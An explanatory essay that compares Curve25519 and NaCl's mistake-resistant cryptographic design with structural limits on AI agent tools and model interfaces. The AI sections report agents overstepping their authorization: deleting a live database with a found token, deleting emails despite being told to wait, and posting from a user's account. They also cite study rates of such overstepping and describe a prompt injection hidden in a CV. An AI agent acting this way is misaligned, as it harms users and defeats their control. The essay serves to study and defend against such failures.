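# Safe-by-Construction Interfaces from Curve25519 to AI Tools and Models

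## What it means to build safety into an interface

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, operating other software as it goes. A company might want an agent to look after its customer records but never delete one. It can write "do not delete records" into the agent's instructions, which works only if the model follows them every time. Or it can connect the agent to the records through software that has no delete function, so that the agent can't delete a record whatever the model does. But then the agent also can't help a customer who legitimately asks to have a record erased.

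Engineers call the second design safe by construction, meaning that a stated kind of failure cannot occur and nobody has to remember a check to prevent it. The guarantee covers only that kind of failure, so an agent with no delete function may still be able to overwrite every record with blanks.

In April 2026, an AI agent working for a customer of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software and databases, deleted the customer's live database. It used an access token, roughly a password for programs, that it had found on the customer's machine. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had settled on deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. A person who deleted the same database from Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the route the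 agent took deleted it immediately. Railway recovered the data and then added the same 48-hour delay to that route, so the same request now does less damage without any change to the agent.

Cryptographers have unusually well-documented experience with fixes of that kind. In 2006 Daniel J. Bernstein published Curve25519, a mathematical curve for setting up encrypted connections. He designed it so that the simplest and fastest way to program it avoids many errors that had broken similar software. It is an open question whether the tools of AI agents and the interfaces to AI models allow anything similar, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of misuse.

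### Primitives, libraries and APIs

A cryptographic primitive is a basic operation, such as key exchange, from which programmers build larger systems. In the version of key exchange that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, everybody knows a number g and a prime q. One person picks a secret number a and publishes gᵃ mod q, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by q. Another picks b and publishes gᵇ mod q. Each then raises the other's published value to the power of their own secret, and both get gᵃᵇ mod q, which they can use as a key to encrypt messages. An eavesdropper sees only the two published values, and if q is large and well chosen, nobody knows a practical way to compute the key from them on an ordinary computer. Another primitive is the digital signature, which shows who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since.

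Few programmers write primitives themselves. They call a library's ready-made functions through its API (application programming interface). An API is the set of functions or requests through which one program uses another.

The design of an API determines many of the mistakes its users can make. Suppose a library offers key exchange and the check of the other side's identity as separate functions. If a programmer forgets the identity check, the program will pass every ordinary test but can encrypt messages to an impostor. An error like this, which leaves software working in tests but open to attack, is an implementation pitfall. *When Security Meets Usability* (2026), a study of APIs for newer cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers, recommends a single function that sets up the whole secure channel and performs the steps internally, so the programmer can't forget one. It also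 recommends keeping the low-level functions available, labeled for experts. Such a function is an escape hatch, which lets a user leave the safe part of the interface.

### Tool calls, model interfaces and refusals

An AI model on its own only produces output such as text. To do anything else, such as read a file or send an email, it needs tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software. The developer gives the model each tool's name, purpose and arguments. When the model chooses a tool, its reply includes a block with the tool's name and the arguments filled in. The surrounding program reads the block, runs the function and returns the result to the model. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) separates choosing a tool from filling in its arguments. A designer can limit the first step by withholding a tool and the second by narrowing what the tool accepts.

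The tool interface is the whole set of calls an agent can make, with the arguments each one accepts. A narrow tool might only archive a message, given the message's number, while a tool that runs any typed command can do almost anything the computer's owner can. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) advises developers to give tool calls fixed, typed fields and avoid free-form strings. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares today's agents to software from before operating systems, when programs had no common, well-defined interface to the hardware. It recommends narrow interfaces for file writes, network access and the use of passwords. In the Railway case, the agent's real tool interface included everything the token on the disk gave access to, regardless of which tools its developers had intended.

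A model's interface consists of the inputs a user or developer can send to the model, the settings they can change and the outputs they can get back. It can be wide, like a chat box that accepts any text, or narrow, like a tax office service where people pick from twenty questions for a model to answer.

A refusal is a model's decision, under its developer's policy, not to carry out a request it could carry out. The interface enforces a structural limit whatever the model decides. The two can look identical from outside, since a record the model was asked to delete remains either way. But a structural limit fails when its designer has overlooked a way around it, while a refusal fails when the model misjudges the request. An ordinary instruction has a similar weakness, because the model has to keep track of it and interpret it correctly.

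In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a second-hand account, the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On the real and much larger inbox, the agent began deleting emails, apparently because the instruction to wait was lost when the model condensed the mail to fit its working memory.

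Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents overstep their authorization when only instructions restrain them. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overstepping and ran four models on them in various set-ups, for a total of 6,864 runs. They deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across set-ups, and more reasoning effort left the overall rate almost unchanged. The tasks reproduce situations already known to lead agents to overstep, so these figures don't give a rate for everyday use, but they do show that an instruction is a much weaker safeguard than an access control.

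Some of these boundaries would be easy to build in. In one case the user let the agent consult a programmers' forum, and the agent posted a reply from the user's account. A read-only forum tool would have prevented this without hindering the task. A boundary for Yue's inbox is harder to build because the user did want deletions, but only after approving them. The interface would need a step outside the model that checks for the approval.

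A structural limit can also make an action harder or slower without removing it. WordPress's *Defensive Data Design* (2026), a short note on software for a world of agents, recommends making it easy to put something in the trash but very hard to delete it, and applies the same thinking to drafting and publishing a page. Railway's 48-hour delay is another example.

### Mistakes, hijacking and deliberate misuse

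A mistake is an error by an honest user or agent. For example, a law professor asked an agent to renumber pages and lost an entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

Hijacking happens when a third party controls a model through hidden instructions. The usual method is prompt injection, placing instructions in text that the model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the model does.

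Deliberate misuse is harm that the user intends. For example, someone might ask a model to write a fake bank message to get a neighbour's password.

The professor would have welcomed a tool that could not delete files. The job candidate would try to get around any limit, but can only try through the CV. The fraudster can use the whole model interface, and wants it to write a polite, convincing bank message, which real banks also want. It is hard to see which function a designer could remove to stop the fraudster without also stopping the banks.

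Bernstein designed Curve25519 mainly to guard against programmers' mistakes. The person who programs the curve is normally honest, and the adversary waits for that person to make a mistake. *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* (Bernstein and Lange, 2024) says that programmers typically write the simplest code that passes some tests, then modify it for speed if anyone complains. A curve on which the simplest code is also secure helps people who already want to be safe. It doesn't restrain people who want to do harm, and nobody expected it to, since a criminal can encrypt with Curve25519 as well as anyone else.

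So the cryptographic case applies most directly to mistakes, which are a significant problem for agents. Zhang and colleagues found that, on matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction, and in 17.6% under malicious injected text.

Some structural limits work against more than one kind of misuse. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the agent write short programs, which a compiler checks before anything runs. The compiler rejects any program that could pass data marked as secret to a destination without permission, whether the program came from the agent's own error, a poisoned web page or a hostile user. But somebody has to mark the data first, and the check would not stop the fraudster's message to the neighbour, which contains no secrets.

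### Mistake-proofing, database queries and Rivest's rope

The idea is much older than AI agents. Manufacturers call it poka-yoke, Japanese for mistake-proofing. Engineers shape a fixture so that a part fits only the right way round, and the worker no longer has to check. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers, uses the term for tools as well. Anthropic's coding agent kept making errors with relative file paths, which start from the current folder, after it had moved to a different folder. The developers changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system and so point to the same place from any folder. They report that the model then used the tool flawlessly. This is one company's remark about one tool, and an absolute path can still point to the wrong file, but the change removed one type of error without altering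 the model.

Most websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. If a programmer builds a command by pasting in what a visitor typed, the database may carry out any SQL in that text. A parameterised query sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), from CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and the FBI, recommends this over cleaning up the input, which attackers can frequently get past. Language models don't have this separation because they read instructions and data as one stream of text.

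The database system MySQL has offered the safe kind of query since 2004. But twenty years later the two agencies issued their alert because attackers had used the old flaw in a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. David C considers the flaw rare in websites now, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

In cryptography the classic complaint comes from Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cryptosystem. In 1991 the US standards agency NIST proposed a standard for digital signatures. To sign a message m, the user picks a fresh random number k and computes, among other things,

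s = k⁻¹(H(m) + xr) mod q

where x is the user's secret key, H(m) is a short digest of the message, and r and s together form the signature. Anyone who checks the signature knows everything in this equation except k and x, so a person who learns k can work out x. One leaked or guessable k gives away the key for good. Rivest (1992), in *Who Holds the Keys?*, objected that NIST made a few suggestions about choosing k but required nothing, and so permitted totally insecure choices: "the poor user is given enough rope with which to hang himself". A standard, Rivest added, should not do that.

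The opposite attitude also has a long history. Bernstein and Lange quote the US National Security Agency, which wrote in 1992 that it knew of no weaknesses in the scheme "when properly implemented", and NIST, which wrote much the same about its own elliptic curves in 2019. Both statements may be accurate, but neither addresses Rivest's point about how likely proper implementation is and who should be held responsible for failures.

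### Two positions on AI

Supporters of structural limits argue that designers should restrict what an agent or model can do through its interface, so that safety does not depend on the model's choices. Others favour judgement. They argue that a person or system has to assess requests and users case by case, because the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why.

Hardly any published work directly compares AI interfaces with cryptographic APIs, so the comparison mostly has to be pieced together from separate literatures. *Don't forget your classics* (2021) traces the advice on cryptographic APIs from the security principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in the 1970s through Peter Gutmann's library Cryptlib and then NaCl, a library that Bernstein helped write. *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (2024) continues that history into the ChatGPT era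 but mainly covers code that AI writes. Work on agents tends to use other models. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* draws on the system calls through which programs reach a computer's hardware, and Odersky and colleagues build on capabilities, unforgeable objects that grant permission for particular actions, which some operating systems have used for decades.

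## How Curve25519 removes common implementation errors

Understanding how Curve25519 guards against programmers' errors requires some knowledge of elliptic curves, but a curve small enough to work through by hand can illustrate most of what is needed.

### Key exchange with points on a curve

An attacker can use a family of methods called index calculus to try to recover the secret numbers in the original Diffie–Hellman exchange. Mathematicians have kept speeding up these methods since the 1970s, so the public prime q has to be very large. In the 1980s Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz independently proposed using elliptic curves, where index calculus doesn't seem to work. According to Kleppmann's *Implementing Curve25519/X25519* (2022), q needs over 3,000 bits to match the strength of a 256-bit curve. A large quantum computer would break both, as Bernstein stressed in *Is elliptic-curve cryptography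 safe?* (2025).

An elliptic curve, for this purpose, is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as

y² = x³ + 3x² + x modulo 13

where only remainders after division by 13 count. The pair (2, 3) is on this toy curve because the right side comes to 8 + 12 + 2 = 22, which leaves 9, and 9 is 3². There is a rule for adding two points: draw the straight line through them, find the third place where it meets the curve, and flip the sign of y there. In numbers, the slope of the line is λ = (y′ − y)/(x′ − x), and the sum has the x-coordinate λ² − 3 − x − x′. To add a point to itself, one uses the tangent, with slope (3x² + 6x + 1)/2y. An extra point, written ∞, plays the part of zero.

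Adding P = (2, 3) to itself again and again gives

2P = (10, 7), 3P = (8, 7), 4P = (12, 12), 5P = (5, 6), 6P = (4, 8), 7P = (7, 4), 8P = (0, 0)

and then the same x-coordinates in reverse order with the sign of y flipped, until 16P = ∞ and the cycle starts again. The number of steps a point takes to reach ∞ is its order, so P has order 16.

Suppose Alice picks the secret number 2 and publishes 2P, while Bob picks 3 and publishes 3P. Alice doubles Bob's point, Bob triples Alice's, and both get 6P = (4, 8). They don't need the y-coordinates, because a point and its mirror image share an x-coordinate, and so does the same multiple of each. Alice can publish only her x-coordinate, 10, and Bob only his, 8, and both still get 4.

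On the toy curve anybody can read the secrets off the list. Curve25519 is the same kind of curve with bigger numbers:

y² = x³ + 486662x² + x modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19

Curve25519's standard base point P has an order slightly above 2²⁵². Bernstein and Lange estimate that the best known non-quantum attack needs about 2^125.8 point additions to find a secret n from nP, far too many to be practical.

### A different test for curves

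Around 2000, several standards bodies published rules for choosing curves, aimed mainly at making n hard to find from P and nP. Bernstein and Lange don't dispute that this matters, but they point out that real software gives an attacker much more to exploit than nP. It processes points that the attacker made up, it takes time that the attacker can measure, and its formulas sometimes give wrong answers. In 2013 they launched SafeCurves, a website that also rates curves on these problems. The central question is whether the simple, fast code that programmers tend to write for a curve will also be secure.

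A curve must first pass the older mathematical tests. The newer criteria cover unchecked inputs, timing and failing formulas, as well as two matters less central to key exchange. The first is how a protocol turns a string, such as a password, into a point. The Wi-Fi security standard WPA3 did this by trial and error, and in 2019 Mathy Vanhoef and Eyal Ronen extracted information from how long the trials took in one implementation. Curves with a direct conversion in both directions don't need trials. The second is rigidity, which limits a designer's freedom to pick a curve with a secret weakness. Curve25519 left its designer much less choice than P-256 did, the most widely used of the curves that NIST standardised. P-256 came from an unexplained starting value supplied by the National Security Agency, which could in principle have tried many values until it found a curve with such a weakness.

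### Public keys that nobody checked

P-256 has the equation y² = x³ − 3x + b, and protocols that use it usually send both coordinates of a point. The usual formulas for adding points on such a curve never use b. If an attacker sends Bob a pair (x, y) that isn't on P-256, the pair will be on another curve with a different b, and Bob's program will compute on that curve without reporting an error.

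The attacker can therefore look for a curve that has a point of very small order. If the order is 3, Bob's secret multiple of that point has only three possible values. The attacker can tell from Bob's encrypted reply which value he got, and so learns the remainder when his secret is divided by 3. Repeating this with points of order 5, 7 and so on from other curves gives more remainders, which together determine the whole secret. Ingrid Biehl, Bernd Meyer and Volker Müller described this invalid-curve attack in 2000.

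The defence is to check that x and y satisfy the curve equation, which takes very little time. Standards typically require this check, but honest users only send points on the curve, so a program without it works correctly in ordinary use. Bernstein lists vulnerability announcements from 2015, 2019, 2022 and 2023, when the attack was 23 years old. They affected software for web encryption, Bluetooth, email encryption and 5G, among others.

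Bernstein (2006), in *Curve25519*, took a different approach and made the check unnecessary. Public keys consist of x alone. On the toy curve there are only thirteen possible values of x, so one can go through them all:

- For x = 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 12, the right side of the equation is a nonzero square modulo 13, so there are two matching values of y and x is on the curve.
- For x = 1, 3, 6, 9 and 11, the right side is not a square. These values are on a second curve, 2y² = x³ + 3x² + x, which mathematicians call the twist.
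- For x = 0, the right side is 0, and the point (0, 0) is on both curves.

Half of the nonzero numbers modulo 13 are squares, and dividing any non-square by the non-square 2 gives a square, so every x that isn't on the first curve must be on the second. The same argument works for Curve25519. Its formulas for multiples of x are also correct on both curves, so an attacker who sends a strange x can choose between only two curves instead of an enormous number.

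The designer can check the curve and its twist in advance. The toy twist would fail, because it has 12 points, counting ∞, and x = 6 belongs to a point of order 3. The successive multiples of that point have x-coordinates 6, 6 and ∞, so anyone who sends 6 to Bob can learn whether his secret is divisible by 3. The order of a point divides the number of points on its curve, and Bernstein used this fact to rule such points out. The number of points on Curve25519 is 8 times a prime, and the number on its twist is 4 times another prime. Both primes are larger than 2²⁵², so the only orders below 2²⁵² are 1, 2, 4 and 8.

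This requirement, which Bernstein and Lange call twist security, also largely explains the choice of the number 486662. The smallest positive values that gave a suitable curve and twist were 358990, 464586 and 486662. Bernstein rejected the first two because each had a prime slightly below 2²⁵², so a user's secret key could in theory equal that prime. Standards and software writers would have had to decide how to handle that case. Its probability is negligible, but he remarked that discussing the question was more difficult than switching to another number.

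Curve25519 accepts any 32-byte string as a public key. On the *Curve25519* web page, Bernstein answers the question of how to validate public keys with "Don't." He makes an exception for some unusual protocols, which he says should reject twelve particular strings. Cryptographers still disagree about whether libraries should reject those strings in ordinary key exchange.

### Points of small order

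Points of order 2, 4 and 8 remain. The 8 in "8 times a prime" is the curve's cofactor. Curves of the form y² = x³ + Ax² + x always have a cofactor divisible by 4, so they always have some points of small order. Kleppmann explains that if a malicious Alice sends a point of order 8, Bob's result is one of only eight points, and she learns the last three binary digits of his secret by working out which one he got.

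Curve25519 deals with this by defining every secret key as a multiple of 8. Eight times a point of order 2, 4 or 8 is ∞, so Bob gets the same result whatever his secret is, and Alice learns nothing. To make a key, a program generates 32 random bytes and sets five of the bits to fixed values, which takes three short instructions. Three of those bits make the number a multiple of 8, and the other two fix its length.

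A programmer could still leave these instructions out. Bernstein and Lange therefore calculated what an attack would cost on a careless implementation, one that uses x-coordinates only but doesn't check which curve x is on and doesn't multiply by any cofactor. The attacker uses small-order points on the curve and its twist to learn part of the secret, then searches for the rest. The costs, in operations, are:

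| Curve | Combined attack on the careless implementation |
|---|---|
| Curve25519 | 2^124.3 |
| P-256 | 2^120.3 |
| P-224 | 2^58.4 |
| brainpoolP256t1 | 2^44.5 |

P-224 is another NIST curve, and brainpoolP256t1 comes from a separate 2005 standard. A standard attack on a careful implementation of Curve25519 takes 2^125.8 point additions, and carelessness barely lowers that number. For P-224, it lowers the number from 2^111.8 to 2^58.4. The last figure in the table, for brainpoolP256t1, is about 25 trillion operations, which ordinary computers can easily perform, even though the curve uses numbers of the same size as P-256.

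As the table suggests, P-256 would be nearly as forgiving as Curve25519 if its protocols sent only x. But they usually send (x, y), so the attacker isn't confined to the twist and can use the much stronger invalid-curve attack. Bernstein explains that the shape of P-256 makes x-only software more complicated, and that programmers tend to take the simplest option. According to Bernstein and Lange, sending x plus one bit of y would have been a partial remedy, but Certicom held a patent on it until 2014. Recovering y also adds roughly 10% to the main computation, and so much software is now written for both coordinates that designers of new protocols have a reason to send both too.

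Curve25519's cofactor can also lead to security flaws. In 2017 the developers of the cryptocurrency Monero, which uses Curve25519, announced that they had fixed a flaw that allowed someone to spend each coin eight times. The security analysis had assumed that every point belonged to the large group of prime order, but the software also accepted the sum of such a point and any of the eight points whose order divides 8, and counted each sum as a separate payment. P-256 has a cofactor of 1, so it has no such extra points. Multiplying secret keys by 8 protects key exchange, but people who build other systems on Curve25519 may have to deal with the cofactor themselves.

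### Secret-dependent timing

The obvious way to compute nP is to go through the binary digits of n from the left, doubling the running total each time and adding P whenever the digit is 1. The extra additions take time, so an attacker who can measure the total time may learn how many digits are 1, and more precise measurements can show which ones. Bernstein lists announced timing vulnerabilities in elliptic-curve software from 2009, in the very widely used library OpenSSL, to 2023, in the Firefox browser.

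Curve25519 suits a method that Peter Montgomery published in 1987, the Montgomery ladder. It keeps two neighbouring multiples, kP and (k+1)P, and does one doubling and one addition for every digit. If the digit is 0, the new pair is 2kP and (2k+1)P. If it is 1, the new pair is (2k+1)P and (2k+2)P. The number 6 is 110 in binary, so on the toy curve the multipliers go

(0, 1) → (1, 2) → (3, 4) → (6, 7)

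and the x-coordinates go

(∞, 2) → (2, 10) → (8, 12) → (4, 7)

The first entry of the last pair is 4, the secret that Alice and Bob shared earlier.

No y-coordinates are necessary because the two points in a pair always differ by P. With x₁ for the x-coordinate of P and A for the coefficient of x², the rules are

x(2Q) = (x² − 1)² / 4(x³ + Ax² + x)

x(Q + Q′) = (xx′ − 1)² / x₁(x − x′)²

In the last step of the example, the first rule turns 8 into 4, and the second turns 8 and 12 into 7. Real programs store each x as a fraction and divide only at the end.

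The secret digit now determines only which member of the pair to double, and the program can select that member by swapping the two. An "if" statement would still take slightly different times for 0 and 1. With b as the digit, a careful program instead replaces x with x + b(x′ − x) and x′ with x′ − b(x′ − x). This swaps them when b is 1 and leaves them unchanged when b is 0, using the same instructions either way. Code like this, whose timing and memory access don't depend on secrets, is called constant-time.

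Programmers can write constant-time software for P-256 too, but Bernstein and Lange argue that the search for speed leads them away from safe code on the older curves, whereas on Curve25519 it leads them to the ladder. They compare methods by the number of large multiplications per bit of the secret. The ladder takes about 9 on Curve25519. The usual fast methods for the older curve shape take 10 to 11, but one straightforward way of making a simple method constant-time raises the count to 24. That tempts programmers to go back to faster methods, which look up precomputed points in tables. The time a lookup takes can also leak the secret, and Billy Brumley and Risto Hakala recovered keys from OpenSSL that way in 2009.

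The SafeCurves criterion for ladders follows the same reasoning. Every elliptic curve has some kind of ladder, so a curve passes only if no other reasonable code for it is much faster or much shorter than the ladder. A general ladder from 2002 for the older shape fails because it takes 19 multiplications per digit. A 2020 version takes 11, which is close, but a patent application appears to cover it, and Bernstein and Lange don't expect it to be used much.

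The fixed length of the secret key removes another leak. Some textbook ladders start at the first 1 bit, so the number of rounds reveals how long the secret is. A 2011 attack used this leak to extract keys from OpenSSL over a network. In a Curve25519 secret key, the leading 1 is always in the same position, so even such a ladder would always run for the same number of rounds.

Even with the ladder, the underlying arithmetic can leak information through timing. Bernstein and Lange print the whole ladder in fourteen lines of Python, apart from two small helper functions, and warn that Python takes longer to multiply some numbers than others. A product that used those lines would compute correct answers but have a timing leak. The processor can also affect timing. Bernstein mentions an IBM chip that took an extra cycle to multiply by zero. A library that already has code for P-256 can also convert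 Curve25519 to the older curve form that P-256 uses and run it through that code, but this loses all the advantages of the ladder.

### Formulas that fail on rare inputs

The rule for adding two points divides by x′ − x. If a program uses it to add (2, 3) to itself, it divides 0 by 0. A programmer will soon notice this, because every test that doubles a point fails, and will write a separate formula for doubling. The tests then pass, but the program still goes wrong if the running total equals P or −P just before it adds P. On a curve with more than 2²⁵² points, random tests will almost certainly never hit that case.

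An attacker who chooses the inputs can sometimes force a case that the addition formula doesn't handle, and Tetsuya Izu and Tsuyoshi Takagi published an attack of this kind in 2002. A full description of addition on the older curve shape typically has six separate cases. Programming them all makes the code longer, and checking which case applies can bring back timing differences.

A formula or method is complete if it works for every input. Montgomery gave the ladder's formulas only for cases where none of the points involved is ∞. Bernstein proved in 2006 that on curves such as Curve25519 the ladder gives the right answer even when a point is ∞, provided ∞ is treated as having x-coordinate 0. Programmers will therefore get the right result even if they have never thought about ∞.

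The ladder isn't the best tool for digital signatures, since checking one means computing a sum of multiples of two different points. The solution came from another way of writing the curve, which Harold Edwards introduced in 2007 and Bernstein and Lange generalised to

x² + y² = 1 + dx²y²

On this shape the sum of (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) has the coordinates

x₃ = (x₁y₂ + y₁x₂) / (1 + dx₁x₂y₁y₂)

y₃ = (y₁y₂ − x₁x₂) / (1 − dx₁x₂y₁y₂)

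If d is not a square modulo the prime, neither denominator is ever zero, so the same two-line formula adds different points, doubles a point and handles the zero element, which here is the ordinary point (0, 1). This does not contradict a 1995 theorem that any single formula must fail somewhere if coordinates from a larger number system are also allowed, because cryptographic programs never use those coordinates.

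Curve25519 can also be written in Edwards form. In 2011 Bernstein, Lange and three colleagues built a signature system on the curve called Ed25519, the best-known version of a scheme called EdDSA. It was partly luck that the curve suited this use. Bernstein had planned its protections for key exchange and published it a year before Edwards's paper appeared, so he couldn't have planned for Edwards's formula.

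Complete formulas also exist for P-256, but they are considerably slower than the incomplete ones. This gives programmers a reason to avoid them, as the Go language's library developers eventually did.

### Two direct comparisons

Comparing two curves within the same program is a better test than listing broken P-256 software, because the same programmers wrote both implementations. A popular curve will have more broken software than a rare one, so a long list doesn't prove much by itself.

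Bernstein and Lange report an example from free5GC, open-source software for running a 5G mobile network. A phone encrypts its subscriber's identity before sending it to the network, and the 5G standard requires networks to support both Curve25519 and P-256 for this. The protocol sends only x for Curve25519 and (x, y) for P-256. In 2023 a vulnerability announcement revealed that free5GC didn't check the points it received. An invalid-curve attack worked against the P-256 option but failed against the Curve25519 option. This is only one program, but the result is what would be expected from the design, and it is hard to explain by differences in programmer skill or testing because both options were in the same software.

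The other comparison concerns ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version of the signature scheme that Rivest criticised in 1992. Like that scheme, it needs a fresh secret number k for every signature. An attacker can recover the private key by learning only part of each k. In 1999 Nick Howgrave-Graham and Nigel Smart did this for the older scheme with 30 signatures, knowing 8 of the 160 bits of each k. If a program runs faster when k is short, an attacker can use its timing to find signatures whose k begins with several zeros, and those are enough for the same kind of attack.

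In *Minerva* (2020), Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues looked for this leak in smart cards and software libraries. They recovered keys from a smart card that had passed two official security certifications. According to Feisty Duck's *Elliptic curve implementations vulnerable to Minerva timing attack*, one of those certifications didn't require laboratories to test for such leaks. Of 13 software libraries that offered ECDSA, 4 had timings that an attacker could exploit.

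Nine of the 13 libraries also offered EdDSA, and none of those nine EdDSA implementations was vulnerable. Comparing 4 of 13 for ECDSA with 0 of 9 for EdDSA is slightly unfair, because one of the four broken libraries did not offer EdDSA. Bernstein later restated the result for the nine libraries that supported both schemes, with 3 broken for ECDSA and 0 for EdDSA. These numbers are small enough that if three failures fell at random among the 18 implementations in those libraries, all three would land on ECDSA about one time in ten.

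The count of nine also comes from Bernstein, who helped design EdDSA. But it is consistent with the final position of the researchers who found the leak. They first announced that the attack also applied to EdDSA in the libgcrypt library, then corrected this to say that an attack path was not clear. Feisty Duck reported that libgcrypt's EdDSA code had a timing leak that an attacker couldn't exploit.

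Bernstein examined each library in the cr.yp.to blog's *Why EdDSA held up better than ECDSA against Minerva* (2019), and his findings make the role of the curve less clear than the totals suggest. The curve didn't help in libgcrypt, whose EdDSA code ran faster for a short k, just like its ECDSA code. The EdDSA code withstood the attack because EdDSA makes k from a 512-bit hash, about twice as long as necessary. Only the remainder of k after division by a 253-bit prime matters for the signature, and knowing that the original number had, say, 500 bits instead of 512 gives no useful information about that remainder. Reducing k before the multiplication would have removed this protection, but the programmers had no reason to add that extra line of code because the simpler code worked.

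Seven other libraries had started from existing Ed25519 code that was advertised as constant-time. Their safety shows that good code was available to copy, but doesn't quite show that the curve makes good code easy to write. Bernstein himself raises this objection, noting that a primitive could be hard to implement safely and its first programmers could simply have taken the trouble. He replies that a detailed comparison of the designs shows that constant-time code is much easier to write for Ed25519. The ninth library, BouncyCastle, is better evidence because its developers wrote their own version in Java. Bernstein at first thought it might be vulnerable, but corrected himself after hearing that they had designed it to run in constant time.

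So free5GC is a more direct test of the curve than Minerva, which mostly tests the whole signature system, including the long hash and the code that came with it. This difference may not matter much to someone choosing a signature system, since they get all of these together. It matters more to anyone who wants to copy the method, because part of the protection came from giving programmers good code to start from.

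Bernstein and Lange say on their website that better choices of curves would have ruled out "most" of the attacks described there, and they repeatedly emphasize that word in their 2024 paper. Preventing some of the remaining attacks requires better decisions elsewhere, such as how a signature system generates its random numbers.

Curve25519 accepts any 32 bytes as somebody else's public key, but users must still choose their own secret keys at random and keep them secret. In the 2006 paper, Bernstein notes that if the first 16 bytes of a secret key were a publicly known constant, a moderately large computation would find the rest, even though the function would still accept the key and produce correct results.

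## What safe cryptographic libraries achieved and what they left open

Key exchange gives two people a shared secret, but a messaging program must also encrypt each message and protect it from tampering. Programmers can make mistakes in these steps that a well-chosen curve doesn't prevent. Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Peter Schwabe tried to prevent those mistakes too, with a library named NaCl (pronounced "salt"), which they announced in 2008.

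### One call instead of nine steps

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a packet of data that nobody else can read or change. Bernstein, Lange and Schwabe (2012), in *The security impact of a new cryptographic library*, list what her program typically does with an ordinary library:

1. Generate a random key for AES, a standard cipher.
2. Encrypt the packet with the AES key.
3. Compute a short digest of the encrypted packet.
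4. Read Alice's secret RSA key from its stored format.
5. Sign the digest with that key.
6. Read Bob's public RSA key from its stored format.
7. Encrypt the AES key, the digest and the signature with Bob's key.
8. Convert the result into a format for sending.
9. Join it to the encrypted packet.

NaCl does all of this in one call:

c = crypto_box(m, n, pk, sk)

Here m is the packet, pk is Bob's public key, sk is Alice's secret key and c is the encrypted result. The nonce n is a number that Alice must use only once with a given pair of keys. Bob gets the packet back with crypto_box_open(c, n, pk, sk), where pk is now Alice's public key and sk is his secret key. To encrypt and authenticate the packet, crypto_box runs Curve25519 on the two keys and uses the result. Authentication adds 16 bytes, which let Bob's program detect any change.

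A programmer who forgets the signature in the nine-step version gets a program that still sends and receives packets but accepts them from anyone. crypto_box has no signature step to forget, and it takes no argument that would let the programmer pick a weak cipher or a short key.

Peter Gutmann's Cryptlib already had a simple interface, advertised as giving programmers strong security in as little as half an hour. The first example in its manual makes six calls, which create an "envelope", name the recipient, push the data in, flush it, pop the result out and destroy the envelope. The programmer has to check the code each call returns, but the example omits those checks "for clarity". If a program copied from it runs out of memory, the program carries on and may corrupt or leak data. The example also encrypts the message without authenticating it, and adding a signature takes extra work.

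Bernstein and colleagues consider authentication perhaps the most important difference between NaCl and Cryptlib. The easiest way to use NaCl produced an authenticated message, while Cryptlib required extra work to add authentication. Programmers who write the shortest program that works will therefore get different levels of security from the two libraries.

NaCl didn't completely eliminate unchecked return codes. In the C++ version, a forged packet raises an exception, which stops the program unless the program catches it. In the C version, crypto_box_open returns −1, which a programmer can ignore. But NaCl never decrypts a packet that fails authentication, so a programmer who ignores the error still doesn't receive the forger's text.

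Several of NaCl's other features respond to particular disasters:

- In 2006 a developer of the Debian operating system deleted a line from OpenSSL's random-number code because a checking tool had complained about it. Until someone noticed in 2008, every OpenSSL key that Debian generated came from a set of only 32,768. NaCl has no such code of its own and takes random bytes from the operating system.
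- Sony signed PlayStation 3 software with the same k every time, the kind of mistake Rivest had worried about in 1992, and attackers computed its signing key. NaCl's signature function derives k from the message and a long-term secret, so the programmer never supplies it.
- In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher decrypted a message protected by SSL, the web encryption of the time, by sending the server about a million altered copies and watching how it rejected them. NaCl checks authenticity before decrypting anything and gives every forgery the same response.

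NaCl's C version also lets a program split crypto_box into two functions, so that it can do the slow curve computation once and reuse the result for many packets. The designers report that most applications used the split version. It is slightly less simple but still authenticates every packet.

### The nonce

The designers left one dangerous choice to the caller. From the key and the nonce, the cipher produces a stream of bytes s, and it combines this stream with the message by exclusive-or (written ⊕), an operation that cancels itself when applied twice. If Alice uses the same key and nonce for two messages, both get the same stream, and

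c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

An eavesdropper can compute the left side without any key, and the right side often gives away a lot about both messages. A repeated nonce can also help an attacker forge messages. Bob decrypts both messages correctly, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem.

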